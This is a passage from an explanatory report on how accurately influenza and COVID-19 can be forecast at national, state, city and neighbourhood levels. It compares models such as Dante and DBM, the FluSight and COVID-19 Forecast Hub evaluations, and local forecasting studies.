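Osthus and Moran measured how much the percentage of patients with influenza-like illness changed from week to week, on a standardised scale. This volatility was highest for states, lower for regions and lowest for the nation, and it fell as the number of patients seen each week rose. Sampling error alone would produce such a pattern. If 3% of patients have an influenza-like illness and each patient is an independent draw, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points with 1,000 patients and 0.05 points with 100,000. Weekly patient numbers in ILINet ranged from under 1,000 in the US Virgin Islands to just under 100,000 in Virginia and in New York City, which reports separately from its state.

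Virginia is at the top of that range. California has more than four times as many residents, but its ILINet providers saw fewer patients. The noise in a state's percentage therefore depends on how many providers take part and how many patients they see, and only loosely on its population. Osthus and Moran conclude that recruiting more providers could improve forecasts without changing the models.

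### How Dante builds a forecast

Osthus and Moran's model, Dante, forecasts at the state level and derives regional and national forecasts from the state forecasts. It must account for large differences between places. Montana's average ILI percentage was about 20% of the national average, while those of Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia were about 250% of it. But states also tend to have mild or severe seasons in the same years. In the mild 2015/16 season, 42 of 53 states and territories were below their own averages, and in the severe 2017/18 season, 47 were above.

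The first part of the model describes the noise in the reports. Let θ be the true share of visits for influenza-like illness in one state in one week, and y the share that ILINet reports:

**y ~ Beta(λθ, λ(1 − θ))**

**Variance of y = θ(1 − θ)/(1 + λ)**

A Beta distribution is a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Here its mean is θ, so the model assumes that reports are right on average. Each state has its own λ, and a larger λ means less noise. A percentage from a simple random sample of n patients has variance θ(1 − θ)/n, so 1 + λ can be read as the size of a random sample as noisy as the state's reports.

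Dante estimates each state's λ only from how erratic the reported percentages are, without using patient numbers. When Osthus and Moran plotted these estimates against the average number of patients on logarithmic scales, the points still lay close to a straight line. This is better evidence for the effect of patient numbers than the comparison between nation and states, because combining states whose epidemics peak at different times also smooths the national average.

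The second part describes the true share, after converting it to log-odds so that the result always stays between 0 and 1:

**ln(θ/(1 − θ)) = common + state + season + interaction**

- The common component is the typical course of a season, from early October to late May, across all states and years.
- The state component is the usual difference between one state and that typical course. It is positive for Alabama and negative for Iowa.
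- The season component is the difference that one year makes in all states.
- The interaction component is whatever remains for one state in one season.

Suppose the common component corresponds to 3% in a given week. With a state component of 0.3, a season component of 0.2 and an interaction of −0.05, the true share is 4.6%. The reported figure will typically differ from this by about 0.7 percentage points if λ is 1,000 in that state, or about 0.2 if λ is 10,000.

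Each component changes from week to week in small random steps, so neighbouring weeks have similar values. The season component's steps run backwards from the last week of the season, so the model's initial assumption is about how unusual late May will be.

The interaction component could fit the past data by itself, but it would be of little use for forecasting because it carries over no information from other states or years. Osthus and Moran therefore set up the model to keep this component as small as possible, so that the other three account for most of the pattern. By November, Dante has estimates of the common and state components from earlier years and is estimating the season component from every state at once. The forecast for a state with few patients can thus use data from other states to account for a severe season. Dante pools data in this way but still gives each state its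 own level, seasonal shape and noise.

In the last step, Dante simulates many possible futures, each with a value for every state in every remaining week. In each future, it averages the state values, weighted by population, to get a value for each region and for the nation. If a region consists of a state of 6 million people at 4% and one of 2 million at 2%, its value in that future is 3.5%. The distribution of a region's values across all the simulated futures is its forecast.

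State values are correlated because a severe season raises them nearly everywhere, and averaging within each future preserves that correlation. Treating the state forecasts as independent would make Dante's national intervals too narrow. The method also makes the forecasts coherent, which many FluSight entries were not and could become only by reconciliation afterwards.

### Dante against DBM

Osthus and Moran compared Dante with the Dynamic Bayesian Model (DBM), which had come fourth of 29 models in the 2017/18 national and regional challenge. DBM combines equations for the spread of infection with a flexible statistical correction. It learns from earlier seasons, but it models each state, each region and the nation separately, with no information shared between them. Its national forecast is therefore direct, while Dante's is bottom-up.

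The comparison covered the six seasons from 2012/13 to 2017/18. Higher skill is better, and lower mean squared error is better.

| Measure | Model | States | Regions | Nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Dante | 0.372 | 0.413 | 0.439 |
| Skill | DBM | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.426 |
| Mean squared error | Dante | 3.164 | 2.441 | 1.921 |
| Mean squared error | DBM | 3.390 | 2.674 | 2.244 |

Both models did worse at each finer level, on both measures. Moving down one level widened Dante's intervals about as much as forecasting two weeks further ahead. Its 90% interval for the nation three weeks ahead was 1.4 percentage points wide, about the same as its interval for a region one week ahead. Its regional interval three weeks ahead was 2.1 points wide, about the same as its state interval one week ahead.

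This shows that a large area is easier to forecast than a small one (question 1), but the size of the gap is less certain. Squared errors in percentage points give more weight to places with a lot of illness. For the same relative error, a place with illness at 250% of the national average has more than six times the nation's squared error, and a place at 20% has only 4% of it. Some of the rise in squared error from nation to states may therefore come from differences in illness levels between states rather than from noise.

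Osthus and Moran acknowledge that the skill score is improper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by reporting probabilities they do not believe. FluSight gave a forecast credit for the probability it placed on or near the outcome, and skill is a geometric average of that credit. Suppose a forecaster thinks the peak will come in week 5, 6 or 7, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and that probability placed within one week of the actual peak counts. Reporting those probabilities earns 100% if the peak comes in week 6, but only 75% if it comes in week 5 or 7. Claiming to be certain of week 6 earns 100% in all three cases.

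A scoring rule like this can reward overconfidence, and Dante's short-term intervals were narrower than DBM's at every level. Dante also had a lower mean squared error, which ignores the intervals, so the scoring rule can't fully explain its lead. But neither measure establishes that the narrower intervals contained the observed values as often as they should have.

Both models also had data that would not be available in real forecasting. To forecast one season, each model trained on all the others, including later ones, so the forecasts for 2012/13 drew on data up to 2018. Both also used the final ILI figures instead of the provisional ones that forecasters see at the time, because provisional state figures existed only from 2017/18 onwards. Both models had these advantages, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their absolute scores.

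Dante then forecast the 2018/19 season in real time, with an added component for data revisions. It ranked first of 33 models in the national and regional challenge and first of 14 in the state challenge. Hindsight cannot explain these rankings, though they come from a single season.

### Did adding up the states help?

Question 3 is whether a bottom-up forecast for a large area beats a direct one. Dante's national forecasts beat DBM's, but this does not settle the question, because the models differ in several ways that could each explain Dante's lead. Dante pools the states, estimates the noise in each state's reports and has no equations for the spread of infection. Osthus and Moran suspect that DBM's equations made its forecasts worse, because the equations treat influenza as a single epidemic when several strains may circulate in one season.

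The state results also suggest that Dante's advantage over DBM came from more than adding up state forecasts, because Dante also led at the state level, where no forecasts are added up. Its lead in skill was larger for states (0.035) than for the nation (0.013), which looks like a better state model whose advantage fades in the national total. But its mean squared error was 7% lower than DBM's for states and 14% lower for the nation, which is what one would expect if bottom-up forecasting brought an extra gain.

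The national figures are also the weakest part of the evidence, because they come from a single series covering six seasons, compared with about fifty series for the states. Dante and DBM had similar national skill in every season except 2016/17, so that season accounts for much of the national difference between them. DBM was slightly ahead in 2017/18. At state and regional level, Dante was clearly ahead in all six seasons.

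A cleaner test would compare two national forecasts, one from the same kind of model fitted directly to the national series and one from adding up DBM's own state forecasts. The closest work that Osthus and Moran cite is by Held, Meyer and Bracher, who found that for norovirus in Berlin, models of the finest available data generally predicted the totals better than models of the totals did. This supports the bottom-up approach, but for another disease and within one city.

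Dante's lead over DBM at state level bears on question 4, whether a small area's model should learn from many areas. Dante, unlike DBM, pools data from many areas, and it did better in every state and territory except Kentucky, Wyoming and Puerto Rico. The models again differ in other ways, so pooling is a plausible but unproven cause.

### Hospital admissions since 2021

CDC issued no forecasts in 2020/21 because there was too little influenza, according to its *About Flu Forecasting*. When FluSight resumed, it forecast hospital admissions instead of ILI percentages. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) explains that the pandemic had changed when people sought care, and that the spread of COVID-19 made ILI percentages hard to interpret. Because FluSight has replaced both the measure and the score, the old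 skill values can't be compared with the new ones.

Evaluators mostly score forecasts of admissions by relative WIS. A value below 1 means the forecast did better than the baseline, which here predicts the same number of admissions as last week. Mathis and colleagues computed relative WIS for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The FluSight ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, had a relative WIS between 0.58 and 1.08 across these 52 places in 2021/22 and between 0.63 and 1 in 2022/23. It did at least as well as the baseline in 47 places in the first season and in all 52 in the second.

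Single models varied far more, with relative WIS in individual places ranging from 0.46 to 12.58 in 2021/22 and from 0.32 to 12.35 in 2022/23. Nagraj, Williams and Turner (2023) studied the same two seasons and found that forecasters generally did not perform consistently across locations, even within one season. Accuracy in a state thus depended on how well the model suited that state as well as on the state's size.

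In the 2023/24 season, however, CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found that relative WIS was generally lower in populous states, such as Texas and California, and higher in places with fewer people, such as Alaska and Puerto Rico. CDC scored the logarithms of the counts, so large states didn't dominate the average. But some of this pattern would appear even if forecasters were equally good everywhere, because small counts limit how much a forecast can improve on the baseline.

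CDC left the national forecasts out of that evaluation because national admissions are so much larger than any state's. The evaluation therefore does not show whether the nation was easier to forecast than the states. The older ILI comparison is still more informative on that question because it uses percentages, which have the same units at every level.

The hospital data show that many states' forecasts can miss together. In late November 2022, when admissions were rising steeply, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained the outcome in only 29% of places, or about 15 of the 52. Well-calibrated intervals would contain about 49 in an average week. Four weeks ahead, coverage in the worst week was 15%. So many simultaneous misses must reflect shared errors rather than independent bad luck in each state, and a national forecast made by adding up such state forecasts would include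 those errors.

Some teams build their national forecasts from the states. Predictive Science, a company that takes part in FluSight, combines its state forecasts using a procedure that accounts for correlations between their errors. For states with low admission rates, it uses a simple statistical model instead of its main one.

The hospital series are also short. Shemetov and Weber (2025) write in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* that, after setting aside the abnormal pandemic seasons, they had effectively two seasons of training data. They also list incomplete first reports among their main difficulties. According to Mathis and colleagues, 83% of revisions to state and territory figures in 2022/23 changed them by fewer than 10 admissions. A change of that size is negligible in a large state but not in a small one. In May 2026, late in the season, when admissions were low, CDC plotted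 Alaska's weekly admissions on a scale from 0 to 8, while the national plot went up to 2,500.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), the newest evaluation to span many seasons, covers six seasons with ILI targets and four with hospital admissions, ending in 2024/25. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the ILI seasons, which fits Dante's success, but not consistently in the hospital admission seasons. The FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, and teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate. These findings mainly concern types of model and team, so they do not overturn the earlier evidence on spatial levels, but they are a reason not to assume that Dante's design would win today.

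Hospital reporting is still incomplete in many states. In 33 states, including California, Texas, Florida and New York, fewer than 80% of hospitals had submitted complete data for the latest week in CDC's forecasts of early December 2026. The national figure was also below 80%. CDC warns that low reporting could make the forecasts less valid. The ensemble's likely range for national admissions in the week ending 19 December was 14,200 to 53,300.

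## Influenza in metropolitan areas and city neighbourhoods

FluSight's forecasts don't go below state level, but researchers were forecasting influenza for individual American cities in the winter before FluSight began. Shaman, Lipsitch and Yang, in *Real-time influenza forecasts during the 2012-2013 season*, describe weekly forecasts for 108 cities, which predicted the week of the peak up to nine weeks ahead. By the last week of December, before most cities had peaked, 63% of the forecasts were accurate. The forecasts also did significantly better than ones based on similar past seasons.

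City forecasts were therefore feasible. In 2026, Kim and colleagues took up the separate question of whether a city does better with its own forecast than with its state's.

### How local were the early city forecasts?

The 2012/13 forecasts used data that were only partly local. For each city, the forecasters took an estimate of influenza-like illness from Google Flu Trends, a service that inferred illness from web searches. They multiplied it by the percentage of patients who tested positive for influenza. CDC published that percentage only for nine groups of states, so all the cities in a group were given the same figure.

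That percentage could change a great deal after its first release. *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2013) reports that CDC's figure for the Northeast in the week ending 22 December 2012 was first 28% and then, a week later, 50%. The revision raised the estimate for every city in the Northeast by 79%. Of 54 revisions that winter, 46 were upward. The 108 cities therefore shared some of their errors, so their results are not 108 independent tests.

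The forecasters also had to estimate infections in the whole population from data on people who sought care. They multiplied by five because that factor had given the best results on average over the previous nine seasons. But the 2012/13 strain seems to have led a larger share of infected people to see a doctor, which made five too high. When a model overestimates past infections, its simulated population runs out of susceptible people too soon. On 11 January 2013 the forecast still put Chicago's peak in mid-December, with a stated confidence of 90–99%, although only Atlanta and Miami among the 12 cities listed seemed to have peaked. Halving the factor delayed the predicted peak in Dallas by two weeks but did not fix the forecast for Chicago.

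In *Influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale*, Shaman and Kramer later tested this kind of model on state and county records of illness, confirmed cases and deaths. Of the three settings they varied, the conversion factor mattered most for accuracy. They recommend estimating it from past data for each new source, which is an obstacle for a county that has just started publishing its numbers.

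*Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States* (Yamana, Kandula and Shaman, 2017) combined 21 forecasting methods for 48 states and 95 cities. On average, the combined forecast missed the peak week by 1.85 weeks, and the individual methods missed it by 1.8 to 3.5 weeks. Weighting the methods separately for larger and smaller populations left the error at 1.85 weeks, so there was no sign that small places needed a different mix of methods. These averages combine cities and states, so they don't show which were easier to forecast.

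### Local and state forecasts for the same area

Kim and colleagues studied forecasts of the percentage of emergency department visits due to influenza, one to four weeks ahead, in 173 Health Service Areas in 31 states. The forecasts covered the seasons from 2022/23 to 2024/25. For each area, they compared a forecast that used the area's own recent data with one that used the state's, and scored both against what happened in the area. The study therefore addresses question 2, whether a direct forecast for a small area beats a top-down one.

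Their main model is a gradient-boosting quantile regression, built from many small decision trees. Each tree sorts past weeks by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether last week's percentage was above 3%, and assigns a number to each group. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. To produce a full distribution, the model learns each quantile separately. For the 90% quantile, for example, training penalises a value that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best value is one that the outcome stays below 90% of the time.

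Kim and colleagues trained a single model on pooled data from all the areas and states, so the forecasts for each area also drew on data from elsewhere. They trained it on the other two seasons and the current season up to the forecast date, refitted it every week from October to March, and combined the results from 100 random subsamples of the training data.

| Weeks ahead | Areas where the local forecast had the lower mean WIS | Average reduction in mean WIS | MAE, local | MAE, state | 95% interval coverage, local | 95% interval coverage, state |
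|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 39.2% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 91% | 59% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 19.6% | 0.98 | 1.15 | 83% | 61% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 11.4% | 1.25 | 1.35 | 78% | 61% |
| 4 | 69.4% | 6.5% | 1.39 | 1.44 | 72% | 58% |

The MAE is in percentage points of emergency visits. One week ahead, local forecasts had a lower WIS than state forecasts in 171 of the 173 areas, with reductions from about 6% to 77% in the middle 95% of areas. Four weeks ahead, the range was from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase, so the state forecast would have been noticeably better for some areas.

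The advantage of local forecasts was smaller for the median forecast alone. They had lower MAE in 96.0% of areas at one week ahead, but in only 53.2% (92 of 173) at four weeks. An official using only the median forecast four weeks ahead would have gained very little from local forecasting. Most of the remaining advantage at that horizon came from better intervals.

The model may have been well calibrated for states even though its state intervals had low coverage of local outcomes. An interval for the Texas average can be narrow because the average is fairly smooth, but Houston may be well above or below it. The local 95% intervals also had low coverage four weeks ahead, containing only 72% of outcomes.

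### Where local data helped most

Local data helped most in areas with a small share of their state's population. Part of the reason is arithmetic, because a large area makes up much of its state's average. Let w be the area's share of the state's emergency visits, A its influenza percentage and B the percentage in the rest of the state:

**State percentage = wA + (1 − w)B**

**Area − state = (1 − w)(A − B)**

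If an area is at 5% and the rest of its state is at 3%, the area differs from the state average by 0.8 percentage points when it has 60% of the state's visits and by 1.9 points when it has 5% of them. The state forecast is therefore a much worse substitute for the area with fewer visits, even though both areas differ from the rest of the state by the same amount.

The gain was also larger in states with more metropolitan areas, where epidemics have more chances to occur at different times. A small population share mattered most in highly urban areas. Kim and colleagues used these patterns to project a one-week gain for every area in their map with more than 250,000 people, with the largest gains in California, Texas and parts of the Southeast. The map extrapolates from the areas with data and shows the absolute difference in WIS, which tends to be larger where influenza is more common.

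### Why the advantage fades

Kim and colleagues report the mean and the standard deviation of the absolute errors. The mean squared error can be worked out from these, since it equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation:

| Weeks ahead | Mean squared error, local | Mean squared error, state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 2.47 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 3.74 | 0.94 |
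| 3 | 4.20 | 4.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4.97 | 5.22 | 0.25 |

A permanent difference between city and state cannot fully explain the results in the table. If a city's influenza percentage were always 30% above its state's, the gap would add about the same squared error to the state forecast at every horizon. The percentage reduction would still fall because other errors grow, but the last column would stay roughly constant, whereas it actually drops by more than 80%.

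Much of the one-week advantage probably comes from knowing where the city is in its epidemic. Suppose a city is at 6% while its state is at 4%, because the city's wave started two weeks earlier. Next week the city will most likely still be well above the state. In four weeks the city may have fallen below the state, and today's 6% is a poor guide to when that will happen. Local forecasts also rely on a trend estimated from noisier data, and an error in that trend matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. These two causes cannot be separated using the published averages.

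### What a manual correction could achieve

Kim and colleagues applied the state forecasts unchanged, but an official could first multiply them by the latest ratio of the city's figure to the state's. If the city is at 6%, the state is at 4% and the state forecast for next week is 4.4%, the corrected forecast for the city is 6.6%. If the city then reaches 6.5%, the correction cuts the error from 2.1 percentage points to 0.1.

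A check by Kim and colleagues suggests that such a correction would recover a good part of the gain. They repeated the comparison with a simple baseline that makes flat forecasts, and the local version again did better. A flat forecast has no trend, so local data can improve it only through the area's current level and usual variability. The official can read the current level from the latest report.

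The correction fails when the city and the state are moving in different directions. If the city in the example has passed its peak and falls to 5%, the corrected forecast is off by 1.6 points and the uncorrected one by 0.6. In 2023/24 the area around Des Moines peaked nine weeks before Iowa as a whole, and its peak was only 13% lower. Rescaling the state curve would have barely improved a forecast for Des Moines, because the two curves differed almost entirely in timing.

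Kim and colleagues did not score a corrected state forecast, so it is unclear how much of the 39% would remain. The result is still good evidence for collecting local data, because the correction also needs them, but it is weaker evidence that a city needs its own forecasting model.

The study also left out areas with fewer than 250,000 people, where chance variation is more likely to outweigh the real difference from the state. The noise in emergency visit percentages roughly indicates where this might happen. If an area has 2,000 emergency visits a week and 3% are due to influenza, random variation alone gives the latest percentage a standard error of 0.38 points. The squared error from chance is then 0.15, which is small compared with the one-week advantage of 1.39. With 200 visits a week, it is 1.46, enough to cancel the advantage.

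By this calculation, local data could remain useful for forecasts one week ahead in areas well below the cut-off. But the calculation assumes that smaller areas differ from their states by the same amount as larger ones, and that reports behave like random samples. Kim and colleagues suspect that smaller areas also have more erratic reporting. Only a test in those areas can show whether local data are useful there.

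The forecasts were also retrospective. As with Dante and DBM, the model could train on later seasons. This is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the comparison.

### The Flu MetroCast Hub

The Flu MetroCast Hub is testing the same question in real time by collecting local influenza forecasts from many teams, much as FluSight does for states. The CDC-supported group epiENGAGE runs the hub from the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where several of the researchers behind Kim and colleagues' study also work.

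epiENGAGE's *Flu MetroCast Hub 2025-2026 Guidelines* asked teams for forecasts every Wednesday from 19 November 2025 to 20 May 2026. They covered the current week and the next three. Since the latest complete data were for the previous week, this meant forecasting one to four weeks past the last observation. The targets were:

- **Eleven states:** the percentage of emergency visits due to influenza in selected Health Service Areas and in each state as a whole. The states were Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Minnesota, South Carolina, Texas, Utah and Virginia.
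- **North Carolina:** the same percentage for seven regions and the state, from the state's own reporting system.
- **New York City:** the percentage of emergency visits due to influenza-like illness, for the city as a whole.

New York's scores are not directly comparable with the others, because influenza-like illness includes other infections. Local forecasting can also depend heavily on one federal data source. When the government shutdown in October and November 2025 paused the national data, the organisers were prepared to open the season with New York City alone.

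epiENGAGE planned to score the forecasts by WIS and interval coverage and to compare local with state forecasts after the season. It registered the evaluation in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable comparison once the results are known. The evaluation will also examine whether the value of local forecasts depends on population density, an area's size and the number of population centres. Because many teams take part, it could show whether Kim and colleagues' result holds for other kinds of model.

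The group does not appear to have published this evaluation by early December 2026. The hub's dashboard, according to MADMC, shows past forecasts and lets users check their accuracy, but this does not replace a systematic comparison. Yarbrough (2026) reports in *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC* that two of Kim's co-authors, Lauren Ancel Meyers and Spencer Fox, will lead one of six new CDC-funded influenza forecasting centres.

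### Inside New York City

The MetroCast Hub treats New York as a single area of more than eight million people. A decade earlier, Yang and colleagues forecast influenza for the city's 5 boroughs and for 42 neighbourhoods of about 200,000 people each, just below Kim and colleagues' cut-off. Yang and colleagues had data by postcode, but the counts were too sparse to use at that scale.

Their measure was the percentage of emergency visits that were for influenza-like illness, multiplied by the share of virus tests that were positive. As in the 2012/13 city forecasts, the test results came from a wider region, so every neighbourhood had the same multiplier. The data ran from January 2008 to September 2013 and included seven outbreaks. Five were ordinary seasons, two of them incomplete, and two were waves of the 2009 pandemic.

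Influenza rose and fell at about the same time across the boroughs. The average correlation between their weekly series was 0.955, ranging from 0.857 to 0.996. The average between neighbourhoods was 0.919, but the lowest was 0.347, and some peaks were weeks apart. Correlation does not measure differences in level, so two boroughs can have a correlation of 1 even if one always has twice as much influenza.

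Noise also lowers correlations. If all the neighbourhoods had identical epidemic curves, independent noise making up about 8% of each series' variance would produce an average correlation of 0.919. The lower average does not by itself prove that neighbourhoods had different epidemics, although peaks several weeks apart are harder to dismiss as noise.

### Linked and isolated models

Yang and colleagues used two versions of the same epidemic model. Both divide residents into people who can catch influenza, people who are infected and people who are immune for a time. The isolated version treats each borough or neighbourhood as if its residents infected only one another, apart from a small fixed number of infections from outside. The network version adds commuting. During the working day, the rate of new infections in area i is:

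**S_i × Σ_j m_ij β_j (infected people present in j / all people present in j) + α**

S_i is the number of susceptible residents of area i, and m_ij is the share of its residents who spend the day in area j. β_j is the transmission rate in area j, and α represents infections from outside the city. Suppose 30% of a neighbourhood's residents work in an area where 3% of people are infected, and the rest stay in the neighbourhood, where 1% are. With equal transmission rates, the average exposure is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.6%, compared with 1% in the isolated model. The model drops the commuting links at night and at weekends. It estimates commuting from population density and distance, so dense, nearby areas attract the most people.

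Each week the forecasters corrected 500 simulations with the latest data. The corrected estimate is an average of the model's estimate and the observation, weighted toward the more certain of the two. If the model's estimate is 2%, the report is 3%, and the report's variance is three times the model's, the corrected estimate is 2.25%. The procedure also adjusts unobserved quantities, such as the number of susceptible people, according to how closely they vary with the observed ones in the simulations. In the network version, a report from one neighbourhood can therefore change the estimates for others.

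For several levels of influenza, Yang and colleagues forecast the week an area would first reach the level (onset), the number of weeks it would stay there (duration) and the total influenza over that time (cumulative incidence). They counted an onset forecast as accurate if it was within one week. Duration forecasts had to be within two weeks and cumulative incidence forecasts within 20%, and both also required an accurate onset forecast.

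Across all versions of the model and both scales, 82% of onset forecasts made one week ahead were accurate for a level of 0.25%, which roughly marks the start of a season. Only 28.5% were accurate for 2%, a level near the peak of a severe outbreak. Once the forecast put the onset in the current week, accuracy rose to 97% for the 0.25% level and 85% for the 2% level. The other targets were harder to forecast, with only 44% of duration forecasts and 54% of cumulative forecasts accurate halfway through the predicted period above 0.25%.

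### When links between areas helped

The table shows how many percentage points the links added to or subtracted from accuracy, for forecasts made from five weeks before to five weeks after the predicted event.

| Areas | Outbreaks | Onset | Duration | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boroughs | All seven | +1.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Boroughs | Ordinary seasons | +2.4 | −3.6 | −5.4 |
| Boroughs | Pandemic waves | +0.9 | +8.3 | +14 |
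| Neighbourhoods | All seven | +4.0 | −1.3 | −2.4 |
| Neighbourhoods | Ordinary seasons | +7.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| Neighbourhoods | Pandemic waves | −2.5 | −2.3 | −1.6 |

Over all seven outbreaks, links generally improved forecasts for boroughs and worsened them for neighbourhoods, except in forecasts of onset. The two gains of 0.9 points were not statistically significant. The borough result also depends heavily on the pandemic. In ordinary seasons, links made forecasts of duration and cumulative incidence worse at both scales and improved forecasts of onset at both. Whether links helped in those seasons therefore depended more on the forecast target than on the choice between boroughs and neighbourhoods.

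Even the overall gain in accuracy for cumulative incidence in the boroughs came from late forecasts. Accuracy rose by 8.3 points for forecasts made after the predicted midpoint of the outbreak. It fell by 4.3 points for those made up to five weeks before the midpoint, so a hospital planning for the weeks ahead at that stage would have been better off with the isolated model.

Links were most useful for forecasting the start of ordinary seasons in neighbourhoods, where they raised accuracy by 14 points for forecasts made up to five weeks ahead. When a neighbourhood has almost no cases, its own data give little indication of when influenza will arrive, but rising numbers elsewhere in the city are a useful warning. Yang and colleagues argue that once the virus has taken hold, local transmission drives the outbreak and the neighbours' numbers matter less. They think the links helped boroughs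 in the pandemic because the virus crossed the city so fast that case numbers rose and fell together, so each area's data helped with the estimates for the others.

They offer two explanations for the harm to neighbourhood forecasts. First, some differences between neighbourhoods, such as the number of schoolchildren or how readily people go to an emergency department, do not spread through commuting. A model that treats them as signs of spreading infection will give wrong estimates for nearby areas. Second, the weekly correction can carry random errors from one neighbourhood's reports into the estimates for another.

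Yang and colleagues examined the effect of noise by replacing the neighbourhood data with averages over three or five weeks. Accuracy rose substantially, and the network model came closer to the isolated one, which supports the explanation. Forecasters could not use these averages directly, however, because each was centred on the week in question and so included at least one later week, for which they would not yet have data.

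They also replaced the estimated commuting between boroughs with census data, and accuracy hardly changed. Poor commuting estimates therefore probably weren't making the borough forecasts less accurate, but the test did not cover neighbourhoods, where the links reduced accuracy more.

The evidence is limited to seven outbreaks in one city, only two of which were pandemic waves. The 42 neighbourhoods provide many forecasts, but these all cover the same seven outbreaks. Staten Island's data also differed because its hospitals mostly recorded influenza-like illness only in patients they admitted.

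This result need not conflict with the success of Kim and colleagues' pooled model, because the two methods share different information between places. The pooled model learned from many places how influenza usually develops, then forecast each area from that area's own recent data. The New York network adjusted each neighbourhood's estimate using current reports from other areas, so noise in those reports could enter the forecast directly. Yang and colleagues' comparison of linked and isolated models addresses question 4, whether a small area's model should learn from that area alone or from many. Kim and colleagues trained only a pooled version of their main model, so their results do not show whether pooling helped. Yang and colleagues did not test whether a borough's forecast, applied to its neighbourhoods, would have done better than the neighbourhoods' own forecasts.

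## COVID-19 in the United States: nation, states and counties

In July 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts of reported COVID-19 cases for the country, its states and territories, and more than 3,100 counties. Universities, companies and government agencies took part, as in FluSight, and CDC began publishing a combined forecast in August 2020. Many of the hub's teams forecast cases at all three levels in real time, whereas influenza forecasts for states and for cities came mostly from separate projects.

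### The hub's case forecasts

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated the forecasts that teams submitted between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021. They kept a team's forecasts only if these gave all seven required quantiles for each of the next four weeks and covered at least half of the weeks in the study period. A team also had to cover at least 50 states and territories for the state analysis, and at least 75% of the counties in each population group for the county analysis. These rules left 9.7 million of the 15 million forecasts.

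| Level | Sets of forecasts | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 22 | 5,136 |
| States and territories | 23 | 280,132 |
| Counties | 15 | 9,415,460 |

Counties account for 97% of the forecasts, but most of the county analysis covers only the 628 most populous ones. Lopez and colleagues divided the counties by population into five groups with equal numbers of counties, with boundaries at 8,908, 18,662, 36,742 and 93,230 people. They expected small counties to look easier to forecast because having few or no cases keeps raw WIS low.

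Relative WIS, which compares each model with the baseline, showed the opposite pattern. Eleven sets of forecasts covered all three levels, and for most of them, though no more than six, relative WIS was lower, and therefore better, in larger areas. Three showed the reverse and one had no clear pattern. The hub's ensemble, which took the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile, had nearly the same relative WIS at every level.

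The baseline predicted that next week's cases would equal this week's, with intervals based on how much cases had changed in the past. Only 7 of 22 teams beat it at state level, while 11 did at national level and six did at both. One of those six, LANL-GrowthRate, did worse than the baseline in smaller counties. The ensemble and the model LNQ-ens1 beat the baseline at every level.

These results bear on question 1, whether large areas are easier to forecast than small ones, but they measure how much forecasts improved on the baseline rather than how close they came to the outcome. Small counts leave less room for improvement, so some of the pattern would appear even if a team were equally skilful everywhere. Lopez and colleagues also think chance variation in small populations probably explains the pattern.

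By the same reasoning, if large areas offer more room for improvement, the ensemble's steady relative WIS across spatial scales means that it missed more of the possible gain for the nation than for the counties.

Scores varied more between teams' models than between places, though the baseline was harder to beat in Colorado, Kansas and Puerto Rico than in Mississippi, South Carolina and West Virginia.

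### When every level missed

Most teams' intervals were too narrow. Their 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of outcomes, and no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% at any level. Only LNQ-ens1's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every level. But its submissions ended in June 2021, so its results exclude the Delta and Omicron waves, when the other teams' coverage fell.

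Coverage was worst when cases were changing quickly. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories contained fewer than half of the outcomes even one week ahead. CDC posted its last ensemble forecasts in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was taking over, and then stopped publishing case forecasts. Those last forecasts had the highest WIS of the period at every level, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at all four horizons. For the nation, only the one-week interval contained the outcome.

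Adding areas together could not cancel the error, because the states shared it. If every state has 2.5 times as many cases as forecast, so does the nation. A shared error can even lower coverage more for the nation than for the states, because national intervals are usually narrower relative to the forecast, so the same percentage error falls further outside them.

Errors probably also had regional patterns. Lopez and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's relative WIS was similar in neighbouring states using Moran's I, which is near 0 when there is no spatial pattern and near 1 when similar values cluster strongly. It was 0.36. They suggest that the models did not fully account for spread between states. The calculation used average scores, so it does not prove that forecasts for neighbouring states were wrong in the same weeks.

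They also sorted the weeks in each state by whether transmission was rising, peaking, falling or at a low point. Most models did better at peaks and low points than during rises and falls. Teams generally predicted too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. The baseline always predicts no change, yet it beat most teams in both phases because its intervals were wider. Wider intervals would have made the teams' forecasts reflect their uncertainty better, but would not have helped a county predict when the next wave would begin.

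### Hospital patients in California

County officials in California needed forecasts of hospital patients as well as cases. From June 2020, the state's health department used an online tool called CalCAT to collect forecasts of the hospital census, which is the number of patients in hospital with confirmed COVID-19 on a given day. CalCAT's archive has enough data from February 2021 to February 2022 to compare forecasts in 55 of the state's 58 counties.

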